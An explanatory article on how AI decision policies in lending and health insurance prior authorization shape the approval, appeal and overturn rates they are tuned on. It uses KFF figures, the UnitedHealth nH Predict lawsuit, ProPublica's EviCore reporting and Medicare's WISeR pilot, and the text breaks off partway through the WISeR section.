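# Tuning AI decision policies on outcomes the policies themselves shape

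## How can a decision policy shape the results it is judged by?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use predictive models to help decide individual cases, such as who gets a loan, whether a health plan pays for an operation, or which applicants reach an interview. A *decision policy* is the rule for deciding these cases. Usually a model gives each case a score, a cut-off separates approvals from denials, and a routing rule sends some cases (often those near the cut-off) to a human reviewer. The organisation then uses its records of repayments, complaints and appeals to adjust the policy and get better results, but the policy helped to produce those records.

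Lending is the standard example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a bank that trains a model on past customers' finances and whether each customer defaulted. The model scores a new applicant's default risk between 0 and 1, and the bank grants the loan if the score is below some threshold. A health insurer can use a similar model for *prior authorization*, its requirement that a doctor get approval before giving certain care. The score might estimate how likely a request is to meet the plan's criteria. The insurer approves high-scoring requests automatically, and a nurse or physician working for the insurer reviews the rest.

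*Tuning* a policy means changing its model, threshold or routing to improve a measured result. The lender, for example, lowers its threshold after a year of heavy losses. The insurer widens automatic approval because so many of its denials are overturned on appeal. *Retraining* is tuning in which the organisation refits the model on data it collected while an earlier version was in use.

An insurer's record yields three rates. The *approval rate* is the share of submitted requests that the insurer approves. The *appeal rate* is the share of denials that patients or their doctors appeal. The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reverses. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the US health policy research organisation KFF, gives figures for the privately run branch of Medicare, the public insurance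 for older and disabled Americans. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded in full or in part. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed roughly 380,000 denials, about 9% of all denials, while patients and doctors did not appeal some 3.6 million.

Newer figures show a higher denial rate and a lower rate of reversal on appeal. *Where prior authorization stands* (Becker's) reports KFF's finding that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that patients or providers appealed. These figures come from a new reporting requirement, so the rise in denials from 7.7% may not be a trend. CMS (2026), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has proposed that insurers also publish the counts behind such percentages.

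A *wrong denial* is a denial of a request that met the stated criteria, whether or not anyone appealed it. None of the three rates measures wrong denials. A reversal on appeal is evidence of one, but only for denials that someone chose to appeal. Many or few of the 3.6 million uncontested denials could have been wrong.

### Four routes back into the record

First, a policy can determine which outcomes anyone observes. A lender that turns an applicant down never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, points out that a lender's later training data may therefore contain only approved loans, a condition researchers call *selective labels*. Each round of retraining can widen the gap. If the model approves fewer people from some group, the next version has fewer examples of that group to learn from, and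 in the extreme case the group disappears from the data.

The decision also affects whether the person repays. Suppose the bank approves a risky applicant but charges a higher interest rate. That makes the loan harder to repay, and some borrowers who would have repaid at the ordinary rate default. Kehrenberg and colleagues think the bank might correct for this by making the prediction conditional on the rate, so that the model estimates one risk for a loan at 8% and another for the same loan at 14%.

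They regard the third route, adaptation, as harder to fix. Customers who know roughly how a bank scores them may rearrange their payments before they apply, which weakens the correlations the model learned from earlier customers. People may also adapt to look riskier. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a hospital patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care and so exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview. The study of such behaviour is called *strategic classification*.

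The fourth route is the policy's influence on reviewers. The insurer's software might display "likely does not meet criteria" before the physician has opened the file. A physician with only a few minutes per case may be inclined to agree. If the physician agrees, the denial is recorded as an expert's independent finding, and when the insurer retrains on that record, it treats the model's earlier guess as the correct answer. Fybish and Susnjak list six types of feedback loop, taken from work by Pagan and colleagues, but don't include influence on reviewers as a separate type. This omission matters for prior authorization, where reviewers' verdicts are often the only labels available.

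A single denial can affect the results in several of these ways at once. A patient whose insurer refuses a scan may give up on it without appealing, which leaves her condition undiagnosed and the overturn rate unaffected. Her doctor may then word the next patient's request differently.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction is *self-fulfilling* if it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and *self-negating* if it makes that outcome less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. A poor score from a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the predicted death. A model that estimates the chance of readmission prompts staff to follow up with the patients it flags, and where the follow-up works, the patient stays out of hospital.

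The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency leads a few depositors to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the withdrawals ruin a bank that would otherwise have lasted for years. Merton noted that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. He worried most about the aftermath, a "reign of error" in which the person who spread the prophecy cites the ruined bank as proof of having been right. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

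Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, drops that condition because it is often hard to know what was true before anyone acted on the belief. He asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. In the lender's case, the risk score helped cause the default if the same applicant would have repaid with a lower score and a cheaper loan, but it was correct if the applicant would have defaulted on any terms.

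The loan file looks the same whether a prediction was simply correct or self-fulfilling. Biggs thinks this is why people inside such a loop so readily mistake it for good forecasting, since correct predictions are common. The best way to tell the two apart is to change the belief at random. In the classic school experiment, researchers picked a few pupils at random, told the teacher that these pupils had unusual potential, and compared their results at the end of the year with everyone else's. Teachers in later repetitions may well have guessed the purpose of the experiment, so Biggs would treat such results as a lower bound on the effect of a sincerely held belief.

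Self-negating predictions cause the opposite mistake. If follow-up care keeps a flagged patient at home, the hospital's data show a high risk score and no readmission, which counts as a false alarm. A useful model can look bad because staff acted on its prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar case, in which American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and spend extra money on them. The districts want these predictions to fail, which makes it harder to train the model and judge its accuracy.

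Fybish and Susnjak distinguish *exogenous* shifts in the data, which would have happened without the model, from *endogenous* shifts, which result from using it. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs, and a recession raises defaults at every bank. By contrast, a triage system may change which patients come and when. This changes the mix of cases but not the link between symptoms and illness. Successful follow-up care, however, changes the link between a patient's features and the outcome. A lender that retrains its model after a recession is adjusting to a change it did not cause. If the lender's own interest rates caused the change, the retrained model will set new rates and the data will shift again.

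### Can a published forecast come true?

Economists were debating this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, published a book on business forecasting in 1928. As Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*, Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for the regular patterns that Harvard's forecasters claimed to find in it. His more basic objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty, where each man tries to guess the other's next move and each guess changes which move is worth making. He expected the problem to be worse in a real economy, which has more than two players.

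Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, gave a formal answer. Grunberg and Modigliani worked with prices. Simon worked with election forecasts, where a published poll may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished *private* predictions, which don't influence events, from *public* ones, which can. They asked whether a public prediction could account for its own influence and still come true.

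Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the argument in one dimension. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A response function R gives the outcome that follows each forecast:

y = R(ŷ)

A forecast ŷ comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which means the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero. The gap is at least 0 when ŷ = 0, because R(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 when ŷ = 1, because R(1) is at most 1. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then the gap is continuous too, and by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1. Graphically, any unbroken line drawn inside a square from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several variables at once.

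Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share ŷ of drivers who will take a back road after a concert, and the share who actually take it is R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.6ŷ. If the service publishes 90%, most drivers expect a jam and only 36% take the road. If it publishes 36%, drivers expect less traffic and 68% take it. If it publishes 56.25%, exactly 56.25% take it, so the forecast is correct. A correct forecast is guaranteed to exist when the drivers' response is continuous, but may not exist when the response jumps. For example, if every driver avoids the road when the forecast is 50% or more and takes it otherwise, the true share is always 0% or 100%, and no forecast can be correct.

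So Morgenstern was wrong to think a correct public forecast impossible in principle, but the 1954 result shows only that such a forecast exists, not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and so might never discover the right number. For markets under uncertainty, which fall outside the simple setting of the 1954 result, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

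There may also be more than one correct forecast. At Merton's bank, an announcement that the bank is sound could come true if depositors believed it, and so could an announcement that it is about to fail, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the first. According to Palacio-Vera, such cases differ from traffic jams because drivers do the opposite of what they expect others to do, while depositors in a panic do the same as everyone else. When people follow each other in this way, the forecaster's main problem is getting them to believe the forecast.

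Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that statistics and machine learning continued to treat the source of the data as fixed until Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of *performative prediction* in 2020. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The older example, an economic forecast, is a single public number about the whole economy, whereas a lender's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and each prediction affects that applicant's life. The applicants' features can change as well as their outcomes.

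### Goodhart's law, and loops that nobody games

People often group all of this under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, in which a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" to control events. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home. Once families know this, they can buy books, which makes the number of books a less reliable sign of what the household is like.

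The law fits the third route, where people adapt to a measure because something they want depends on it, but it is a poor guide to the other routes. Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation service that sends drivers down the road it predicts will be fastest after a big event. Enough drivers follow the advice to congest the road, which makes the prediction false. The drivers believed the service and wanted to get home, and none of them manipulated anything. A lender's rejected applicants can ignore its model entirely, and the next training set will still not show whether they would have repaid.

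## What do approval, appeal and overturn rates measure?

An insurer's approval rate rises when it stops refusing requests it should grant. But the rate also depends on which requests arrive, so it can change even if the insurer judges cases the same way. In KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage in 2024, UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of requests, the highest share among the big insurers, and Elevance Health denied 4.2%, the lowest. UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per enrollee, while Elevance received 3.0. Multiplying these by the denial rates gives almost the same number of denials per enrollee, 0.128 for UnitedHealth and 0.126 for Elevance.

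| 2024 | Requests per enrollee | Denial rate | Denials per 100 enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 12.6 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 12.8 |
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 12.8 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 35.7 |
| Traditional Medicare | 0.02 | 22.9% | 0.5 |

The insurers rank quite differently in the last column, which is the product of KFF's rounded figures, than they do by denial rate. Centene and UnitedHealth have similar denial rates, but Centene issues nearly three times as many denials per member. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has the highest denial rate in the table but by far the fewest denials, because it requires prior authorization for only a few services.

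Denials per enrollee don't measure accuracy either. KFF attributes the differences in request volume to some mix of which services need authorization, which doctors are exempt, how burdensome each insurer's process is and how sick the members are. If a doctor decides a request isn't worth the paperwork, the patient goes without the care and no denial appears in the record.

The overall rate also averages over different kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports findings by the inspector general of the US health department on care after a hospital stay. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% for skilled nursing facilities, compared with less than 8% for all services. Two insurers with identical policies would therefore report different approval rates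 if one had more members recovering from strokes. Denials also include partial denials, such as when an insurer approves ten of fourteen requested therapy sessions. Partial denials made up 27% of the 2024 total.

### How exempting reliable doctors lowers the approval rate

Some insurers waive prior authorization for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, a practice called *gold carding*. The threshold might be a past approval rate of 90%. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that heavy use of gold carding can lower an insurer's reported approval rate, because the remaining requests come from doctors with weaker approval records.

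Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Reliable doctors send 600, and the insurer denies 2% of these, or 12. Other doctors send 400, and it denies 15%, or 60. It denies 72 in total and reports an approval rate of 92.8%. If it then exempts the reliable doctors from sending requests, it receives only the other 400, denies the same 60 and reports an approval rate of 85%. The reported rate falls even though patients face fewer denials and doctors do less paperwork.

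Requiring more authorizations can raise the approval rate. If, instead of exempting anyone, the insurer starts to require authorization for a routine service, it might receive 1,000 extra requests and deny only ten. Denials would rise from 72 to 82, but the approval rate would also rise, from 92.8% to 95.9%. A reader who saw only the approval rates would prefer this change to the exemption.

### What the unappealed denials could hide

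The appeal rate depends on whether patients understand the denial letter, how ill they are, and whether their doctor has staff to write the appeal. In 2024 it ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS Health. Across Medicare Advantage it rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. The rise could mean that insurers made more bad denials, or that doctors became better at contesting denials.

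The appeal rate matters most for what it implies about the overturn rate. Let *a* be the appeal rate, *o* the overturn rate, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that the insurer would have reversed if someone had appealed. The share of all denials that are reversible is then

r = a × o + (1 − a) × u

Everything in this formula is on record except *u*. With the 2024 rates of 11.5% and 80.7%, the first term is 9.3%. So *r* is 9.3% if no unappealed denial would have been reversible (*u* = 0), and about 97.8% (9.3% + 88.5%) if all of them would have been (*u* = 100%). The data alone cannot narrow this range, which runs from the roughly 380,000 known reversals to about 4 million.

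The width of the range is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. The overturn rate moves the range up or down but does nothing to narrow it. The inspector general's figures show how far the two can come apart:

| Medicare Advantage denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible reversible share | Highest possible reversible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
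| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

The overturn rate is almost three times as high for denials of skilled nursing as for denials of long-term hospital care. The share of all denials that patients are known to have had reversed differs much less, at 17% and 13%.

People choose which denials to contest, so the unappealed cases may not resemble the appealed ones. If the two groups were alike, the reversible share would be 80.7%. If people mostly appeal the strongest cases, *u* is lower than *o* and 80.7% is an upper limit. Figures from traditional Medicare for 2022 are consistent with people appealing the strongest cases. Patients and suppliers appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed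 19.6% and won 26.3%. Kaiser's 2024 figures don't fit this pattern, since it had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest overturn rate (51.0%) of the large insurers.

The reverse is also plausible, because patients who are confused, alone or close to death may have the best claims to care and be the least able to pursue them. Arguing about which tendency is stronger can't settle the size of *u*, but a random audit that included unappealed denials would estimate it directly. Even a modest value matters. If the insurers would have reversed one unappealed denial in ten, the reversible share of all denials would be about 18%, twice the share on record.

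### What a reversal says about the denial

These bounds concern *reversible* denials, which aren't always wrong. KFF says a high overturn rate could mean that the insurer should have approved the requests initially, or that the requests lacked documents that doctors supplied on appeal. In the second case, the patient may have met the criteria all along, but the first reviewer couldn't have known. If half of the 2024 reversals happened this way, the lower bound on denials that were mistaken given the evidence then in the file would fall from 9.3% to about 4.6% of all denials.

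Denials overturned because the judgement was mistaken are a reason to change the model or its threshold, whereas those overturned because documents were missing are a reason to change the form or have someone phone the doctor before denying anything. An insurer that records only "overturned" can't tell which change it needs. In both cases the denial delays care, even if it is promptly reversed. The inspector general found that initial denials delayed the three kinds of post-acute care by five to six days on average.

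Insurers also have their own reasons to reverse denials. KFF's August 2026 analysis found that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individually bought insurance. Denials that Medicare Advantage insurers uphold on appeal go automatically to an independent reviewer, while the other two markets have no automatic outside medical review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of this review may make Medicare Advantage insurers examine denials more closely at the first appeal, which would raise their overturn rate.

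KFF's July analysis also points to star ratings, the public quality scores that Medicare gives plans. Losing before the independent reviewer hurts a plan's rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse its denial whenever someone appeals, whatever the merits. If so, a high overturn rate measures how much the insurer wants to avoid independent review.

The figures for individual companies only partly support these explanations. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, which has automatic outside review, and 54% in the marketplace, as one would expect if outside review made the difference. But Kaiser overturned only 40% in Medicare Advantage, and UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic outside review. The other insurers that KFF compared in Medicaid managed care overturned between 22% and 48%. Outside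 review may well lead insurers to reverse more denials at the first level of appeal, but company practice, the services involved and the quality of the original requests must also matter a good deal.

Upholding a denial is no more conclusive than reversing one. The second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake, perhaps because both saw the same score. The bounds above assume that every appeal was decided correctly. Without that assumption, the range for wrong denials would be even wider.

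### Why 2024 and 2025 don't make a trend

In KFF's Medicare Advantage figures, the denial rate rose from 7.7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, and the rate of reversals on appeal fell from 80.7% to 67%. At least part of the change comes from KFF compiling the two years' figures differently, but some of it may be real.

The 2024 figures combine the counts that all Medicare Advantage insurers report to the government. For 2025, KFF collected percentages from the websites of the six largest insurers, which cover 69% of enrollees. The 12% and the 67% also refer only to standard requests. Insurers denied 10% of urgent requests.

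Weighting also affects the average denial rate. Most insurers published no counts of requests for 2025, so KFF averaged their percentages, weighted by membership. This gives an insurer with few requests per member more influence than it would have if all requests were pooled. If UnitedHealth and Elevance had equal membership, their 2024 figures would give a pooled denial rate of 6.4% and a membership-weighted average of 8.5%, which is a third higher for the same decisions.

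The overturn rate can be distorted in the same way. Kaiser's overturn rate is comparatively low, but its members rarely appeal, so it has little effect on the overall rate when all appeals are pooled. In an average weighted by membership, Kaiser's rate counts in proportion to its size.

The 2025 data can't be used to calculate bounds either, because insurers did not have to publish how many denials were appealed. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. Finding a trend would require applying the same method to both years, preferably for the same services and insurers.

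### The "90% error rate"

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a model made by its subsidiary naviHealth. The model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to predict how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that UnitedHealth used the model to override doctors while knowing that it "has a 90% error rate", and that the company persisted because only "roughly 0.2%" of policyholders would appeal.

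Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, found the 90% figure circulating as breaking news in September 2026, nearly three years after the suit began. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that it refers to the share of *challenged* denials that were reversed. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) supports this reading, since the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or before administrative law judges. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but cannot yet prove.

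If both numbers are exactly right, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Because the other 99,800 remain unexamined, the formula gives a reversible share of anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, which is hardly a constraint. The plaintiffs' claim that appeals are rare also weakens their claim of a high success rate as evidence, because the rarer appeals are, the less their success rate reveals about the other denials.

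A 90% overturn rate isn't the model's error rate. nH Predict estimates a length of stay, so its error is the gap between that estimate and the care the patient turned out to need. That gap would have to be measured for all patients, including those whose care UnitedHealth paid for in full. The overturn rate isn't the error rate of the insurer's decisions either. If an insurer denied 12 of every 100 requests and 90% of those denials were wrong, wrong denials would make up about 11% of its decisions.

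The 0.2% also has a weak source, because the plaintiffs take it from a KFF report on 2021 claims in marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. The inspector general's figures for skilled nursing denials are closer to the dispute, although they cover many insurers and don't separate out cases that involved nH Predict. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, ninety times the alleged rate, and won 95% of the appeals, so an overturn rate of 90% is plausible for this kind of care. These figures also help the plaintiffs, because they put known reversals at about 17% of all skilled nursing denials instead of a fraction of 1%.

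UnitedHealth asked the plaintiffs to state their basis for both numbers. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Morbey and colleagues, 2026) attaches their answers from September 2025. The plaintiffs cited reporting by the health news outlet STAT, three former naviHealth employees, a Senate investigation, and consultations with more than 150 people who believed the tool had played a part in their denials. They gave no measured rate and objected that UnitedHealth had not yet produced the evidence they needed. People who contact a lawyer about a denial are an even more selective group than people who appeal one, so their accounts can show that something went wrong in particular cases, but not how often.

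UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% and 0.2% claims in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and adds that the reversal figure appears to come from data on the whole market, not from its own plans. A spokesperson quoted by Hilton (2025), in *Minnesota judge*, said that medical directors make all coverage decisions and that the tool only suggests what care a patient should receive. If so, the overturn rate reflects the directors' judgement at least as much as the model's output. The model may still be at fault, because reviewers may feel pressure to follow its score. The plaintiffs allege that managers disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from it.

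The plaintiffs' cases show the limits of appeals as a test. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care after less than three weeks. The company rejected his family's appeal. Carol Clemens, another plaintiff, also lost an appeal, according to Hilton. Scoring nH Predict by its overturn rate would count both denials as correct, although the plaintiffs allege that they were wrongful.

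In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the one for breach of contract continue. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because in a September *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) the magistrate judge postponed the plaintiffs' expert evidence to mid-October and told both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines. The case had not yet reached trial, where the 90% figure could be tested. The documents UnitedHealth must produce might allow a real estimate if they include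 the model's predictions for patients who never appealed.

### Appeals against removed posts

Online platforms face a similar problem when users appeal the removal of a post. The platform normally still has the post, so the second reviewer can judge the same material as the first, and a missing document will seldom explain a reversal. An appeal may also take a few clicks instead of a letter from a doctor. But users still choose which removals to contest, so the same formula for the bounds applies.

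Reporting rules differ in whether they require information about errors. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. For automated moderation, they must also publish indicators of accuracy and of the possible rate of error. The American rule behind KFF's 2025 figures requires insurers to publish the percentages of requests they approved, denied and approved after appeal, along with their response times. It does not require them to estimate how many denials were wrong.

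## What happens when a policy is tuned to those rates?

An insurer can improve any of these rates without deciding any more cases correctly. It can raise the approval rate by requiring authorization for routine care and then granting it. It can lower the overturn rate by upholding more denials on appeal, whether or not the denials were right. To lower the appeal rate, it can make appeals harder to file or concentrate its denials on people who rarely file them. If it mainly wants to spend less, it can send more requests to human reviewers, who may deny what the software would have approved.

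Concentrating denials on people who rarely appeal is probably the hardest of these to notice, because a tuning process that counts only savings and reversals can do this without anyone intending it.

### Denying people who rarely appeal

Suppose an insurer has two groups of borderline cases, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. Half the people in each group meet the criteria, but the model can't distinguish them from the rest. The only people who appeal are those the insurer wrongly denied, and they always win. In group A, 40% of the people wrongly denied file an appeal, but in group B only 5% do, perhaps because their doctors have nobody to handle the paperwork. Compared with approving a request, a denial that stands saves the insurer 1 unit, and a reversed denial costs it 6.

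If the insurer denies everyone, 200 people in A and 25 in B appeal and win. It saves 1,775 on the denials that stand and loses 1,350 on the reversals, for a net saving of 425. Denying group A loses 400 (800 saved and 1,200 spent), while denying group B gains 825 (975 saved and 150 spent). The insurer therefore profits most by approving everyone in A and denying everyone in B.

| Policy | Denials | Reversals | Reversals per denial | Net saving | Wrong denials left standing |
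|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny A and B | 2,000 | 225 | 11.25% | 425 | 775 |
| Approve A, deny B | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 825 | 475 |
| Deny A, approve B | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | −400 | 300 |

After tuning, the insurer can report that its approval rate in these cases has risen from zero to 50%, that reversals per denial have fallen from 11.25% to 2.5%, and that its savings have nearly doubled. But half of its denials are still wrong. Its overall error rate is also still 50%, because it now approves 500 people in A who don't meet the criteria.

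The tuned policy makes fewer wrong denials, 500 instead of 1,000, simply because it denies fewer people. The reverse policy in the last row also makes 500, but appeals correct 200 of them, compared with 25 under the tuned policy. The reverse policy has the most reversals per denial and the lowest net saving of the three, yet it leaves the fewest people without care they were entitled to. The overturn rate is 100% for all three policies, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

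A little algebra shows how weak the check on group B is. Let *w* be the share of a group's denials that are wrong, and *a* the share of wrongly denied people who appeal. A denial then ends in reversal with probability *wa*, and on average it saves

(1 − wa) − 6wa = 1 − 7wa

Denying a group is profitable if *wa* is below 1/7, or about 14%. In group A, where *a* is 40%, that means fewer than about 36% of the denials can be wrong. In group B, where *a* is 5%, *wa* can never exceed 5%, so denying the whole group would be profitable even if everyone in it met the criteria. The penalty would have to be much larger to change this. With half the denials wrong, the cost of each reversal would have to rise from 6 to more than 39 before denying group B lost money.

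The insurer doesn't have to include money in the objective. Suppose it trains a model to predict which denials it will have to reverse, and treats the rest as correct. In its records, 20% of group A's denials were reversed, compared with 2.5% of group B's. The model learns that a denial in group B is one-eighth as likely to be reversed, although denials in both groups are wrong equally often. It can learn this without a field marked "unlikely to appeal", because age, postcode or clinic name may predict appeals well enough.

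In practice, people with weak claims also appeal, and reviewers make mistakes. A real model could also partly predict which borderline cases deserve approval. These complications change the numbers, but tuning still shifts denials towards people who don't appeal, as long as the insurer learns about its errors mainly from those who do.

### Making appeals harder

An insurer can also make group A more like group B by making it harder to appeal. If it adds enough forms and phone calls to halve the number of appeals, only 100 of the people it wrongly denies in A will appeal. Denying A then saves 900 and costs 600, so the insurer goes back to denying everyone. Its decisions are the same as they were originally, but only about 5.6% of its denials are reversed, half the original rate.

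A company can obstruct the original request too. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Carelon, which reviews requests for insurers, had paid $13 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit about its methods. According to the suit, Carelon set its fax machines to receive only five to ten pages and then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations in court and admitted no fault. If the allegation was true, the company's data would have shown many doctors failing to send their paperwork.

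### EviCore's "dial"

That investigation, by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, focused mainly on EviCore, which the insurer Cigna owns. EviCore reviews requests for insurers that together cover about 100 million people. Its algorithm estimates the chance that a request will be approved and can approve it automatically. The algorithm can't deny requests, so it sends doubtful ones to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue the final denial.

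Five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore could adjust how many requests went to review, and some insiders called this control "the dial". With the cut-off at 75%, the software approves any request that scores 75% or more. If EviCore raises the cut-off to 95%, requests that score between 75% and 95% also go to reviewers, who will deny some of them.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, 100 score below 75% and 200 score between 75% and 95%. Reviewers deny 40% of the low scorers and 10% of the middle group. Raising the cut-off for review from 75% to 95% triples the number of reviews, from 100 to 300, and increases denials from 40 to 60. The model and the medical guidelines stay the same, and a doctor still signs every denial.

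The 20 extra denials aren't necessarily wrong. The reviewers may have caught requests that the software should not have approved, and finding such mistakes in a sample of automatic approvals would give a company good reason to raise the cut-off. But the former employees said EviCore adjusted the algorithm when it wasn't producing enough savings to justify its contracts, sometimes without telling the insurer. It also lowered the cut-off when doctors or employers complained about too many rejections. As with appeals in the two-group example, the people who protest get an easier policy.

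Some of EviCore's contracts let it profit directly from lower spending. Under these "risk contracts", EviCore took responsibility for paying a category of claims. For example, if an insurer had been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore kept the cost below that, it could keep the difference or split it with the insurer. EviCore can therefore also profit when doctors stop requesting scans. In a 2019 presentation to Vermont's Medicaid programme, EviCore showed that requests for radiology had fallen by 16%, and requests for cardiology by 38% in a little over a year. The company attributes such falls to doctors learning to order fewer inappropriate tests, whereas doctors told ProPublica that the process discourages legitimate requests too. The number of requests alone can't show which explanation is right.

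Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce doctors' administrative work. It said that savings follow naturally from better care and less waste, and that the teams who develop the algorithms and negotiate contracts are separate from the reviewers. It added that doctors can appeal and that EviCore monitors the results to improve its decisions. But separating the teams wouldn't prevent the effect the former employees described, because a reviewer can apply the guidelines conscientiously to each case while someone else decides how many cases to send. EviCore can also learn little from appeals about denials that nobody contests.

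ProPublica's evidence for how EviCore used the dial comes mostly from former employees who spoke anonymously. ProPublica also found that EviCore had denied almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, since 2021, compared with about 7% in Medicare Advantage in 2022. The comparison is weak evidence because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures that insurers are more likely to question. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any rules. He was more concerned about contracts that pay a reviewer for reducing claims.

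The investigation included John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder in Ohio whose doctor wanted to examine his heart with a catheter. After EviCore refused twice, the doctor gave up and ordered a cheaper stress test, which EviCore approved. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the night after the test. Three of the four cardiology experts who reviewed the case for ProPublica thought the catheter examination was appropriate, while the fourth would have started with the stress test. EviCore's record of the case would contain two denials, one approval and no successful appeal.

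### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a government programme, pays private companies partly according to what they deny. CMS began it in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and it is due to run until the end of 2031. It introduced prior authorization for a set of services in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that WISeR covers 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for pain.

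A technology company in each state reviews the requests using AI. Doctors can treat a patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every denial.

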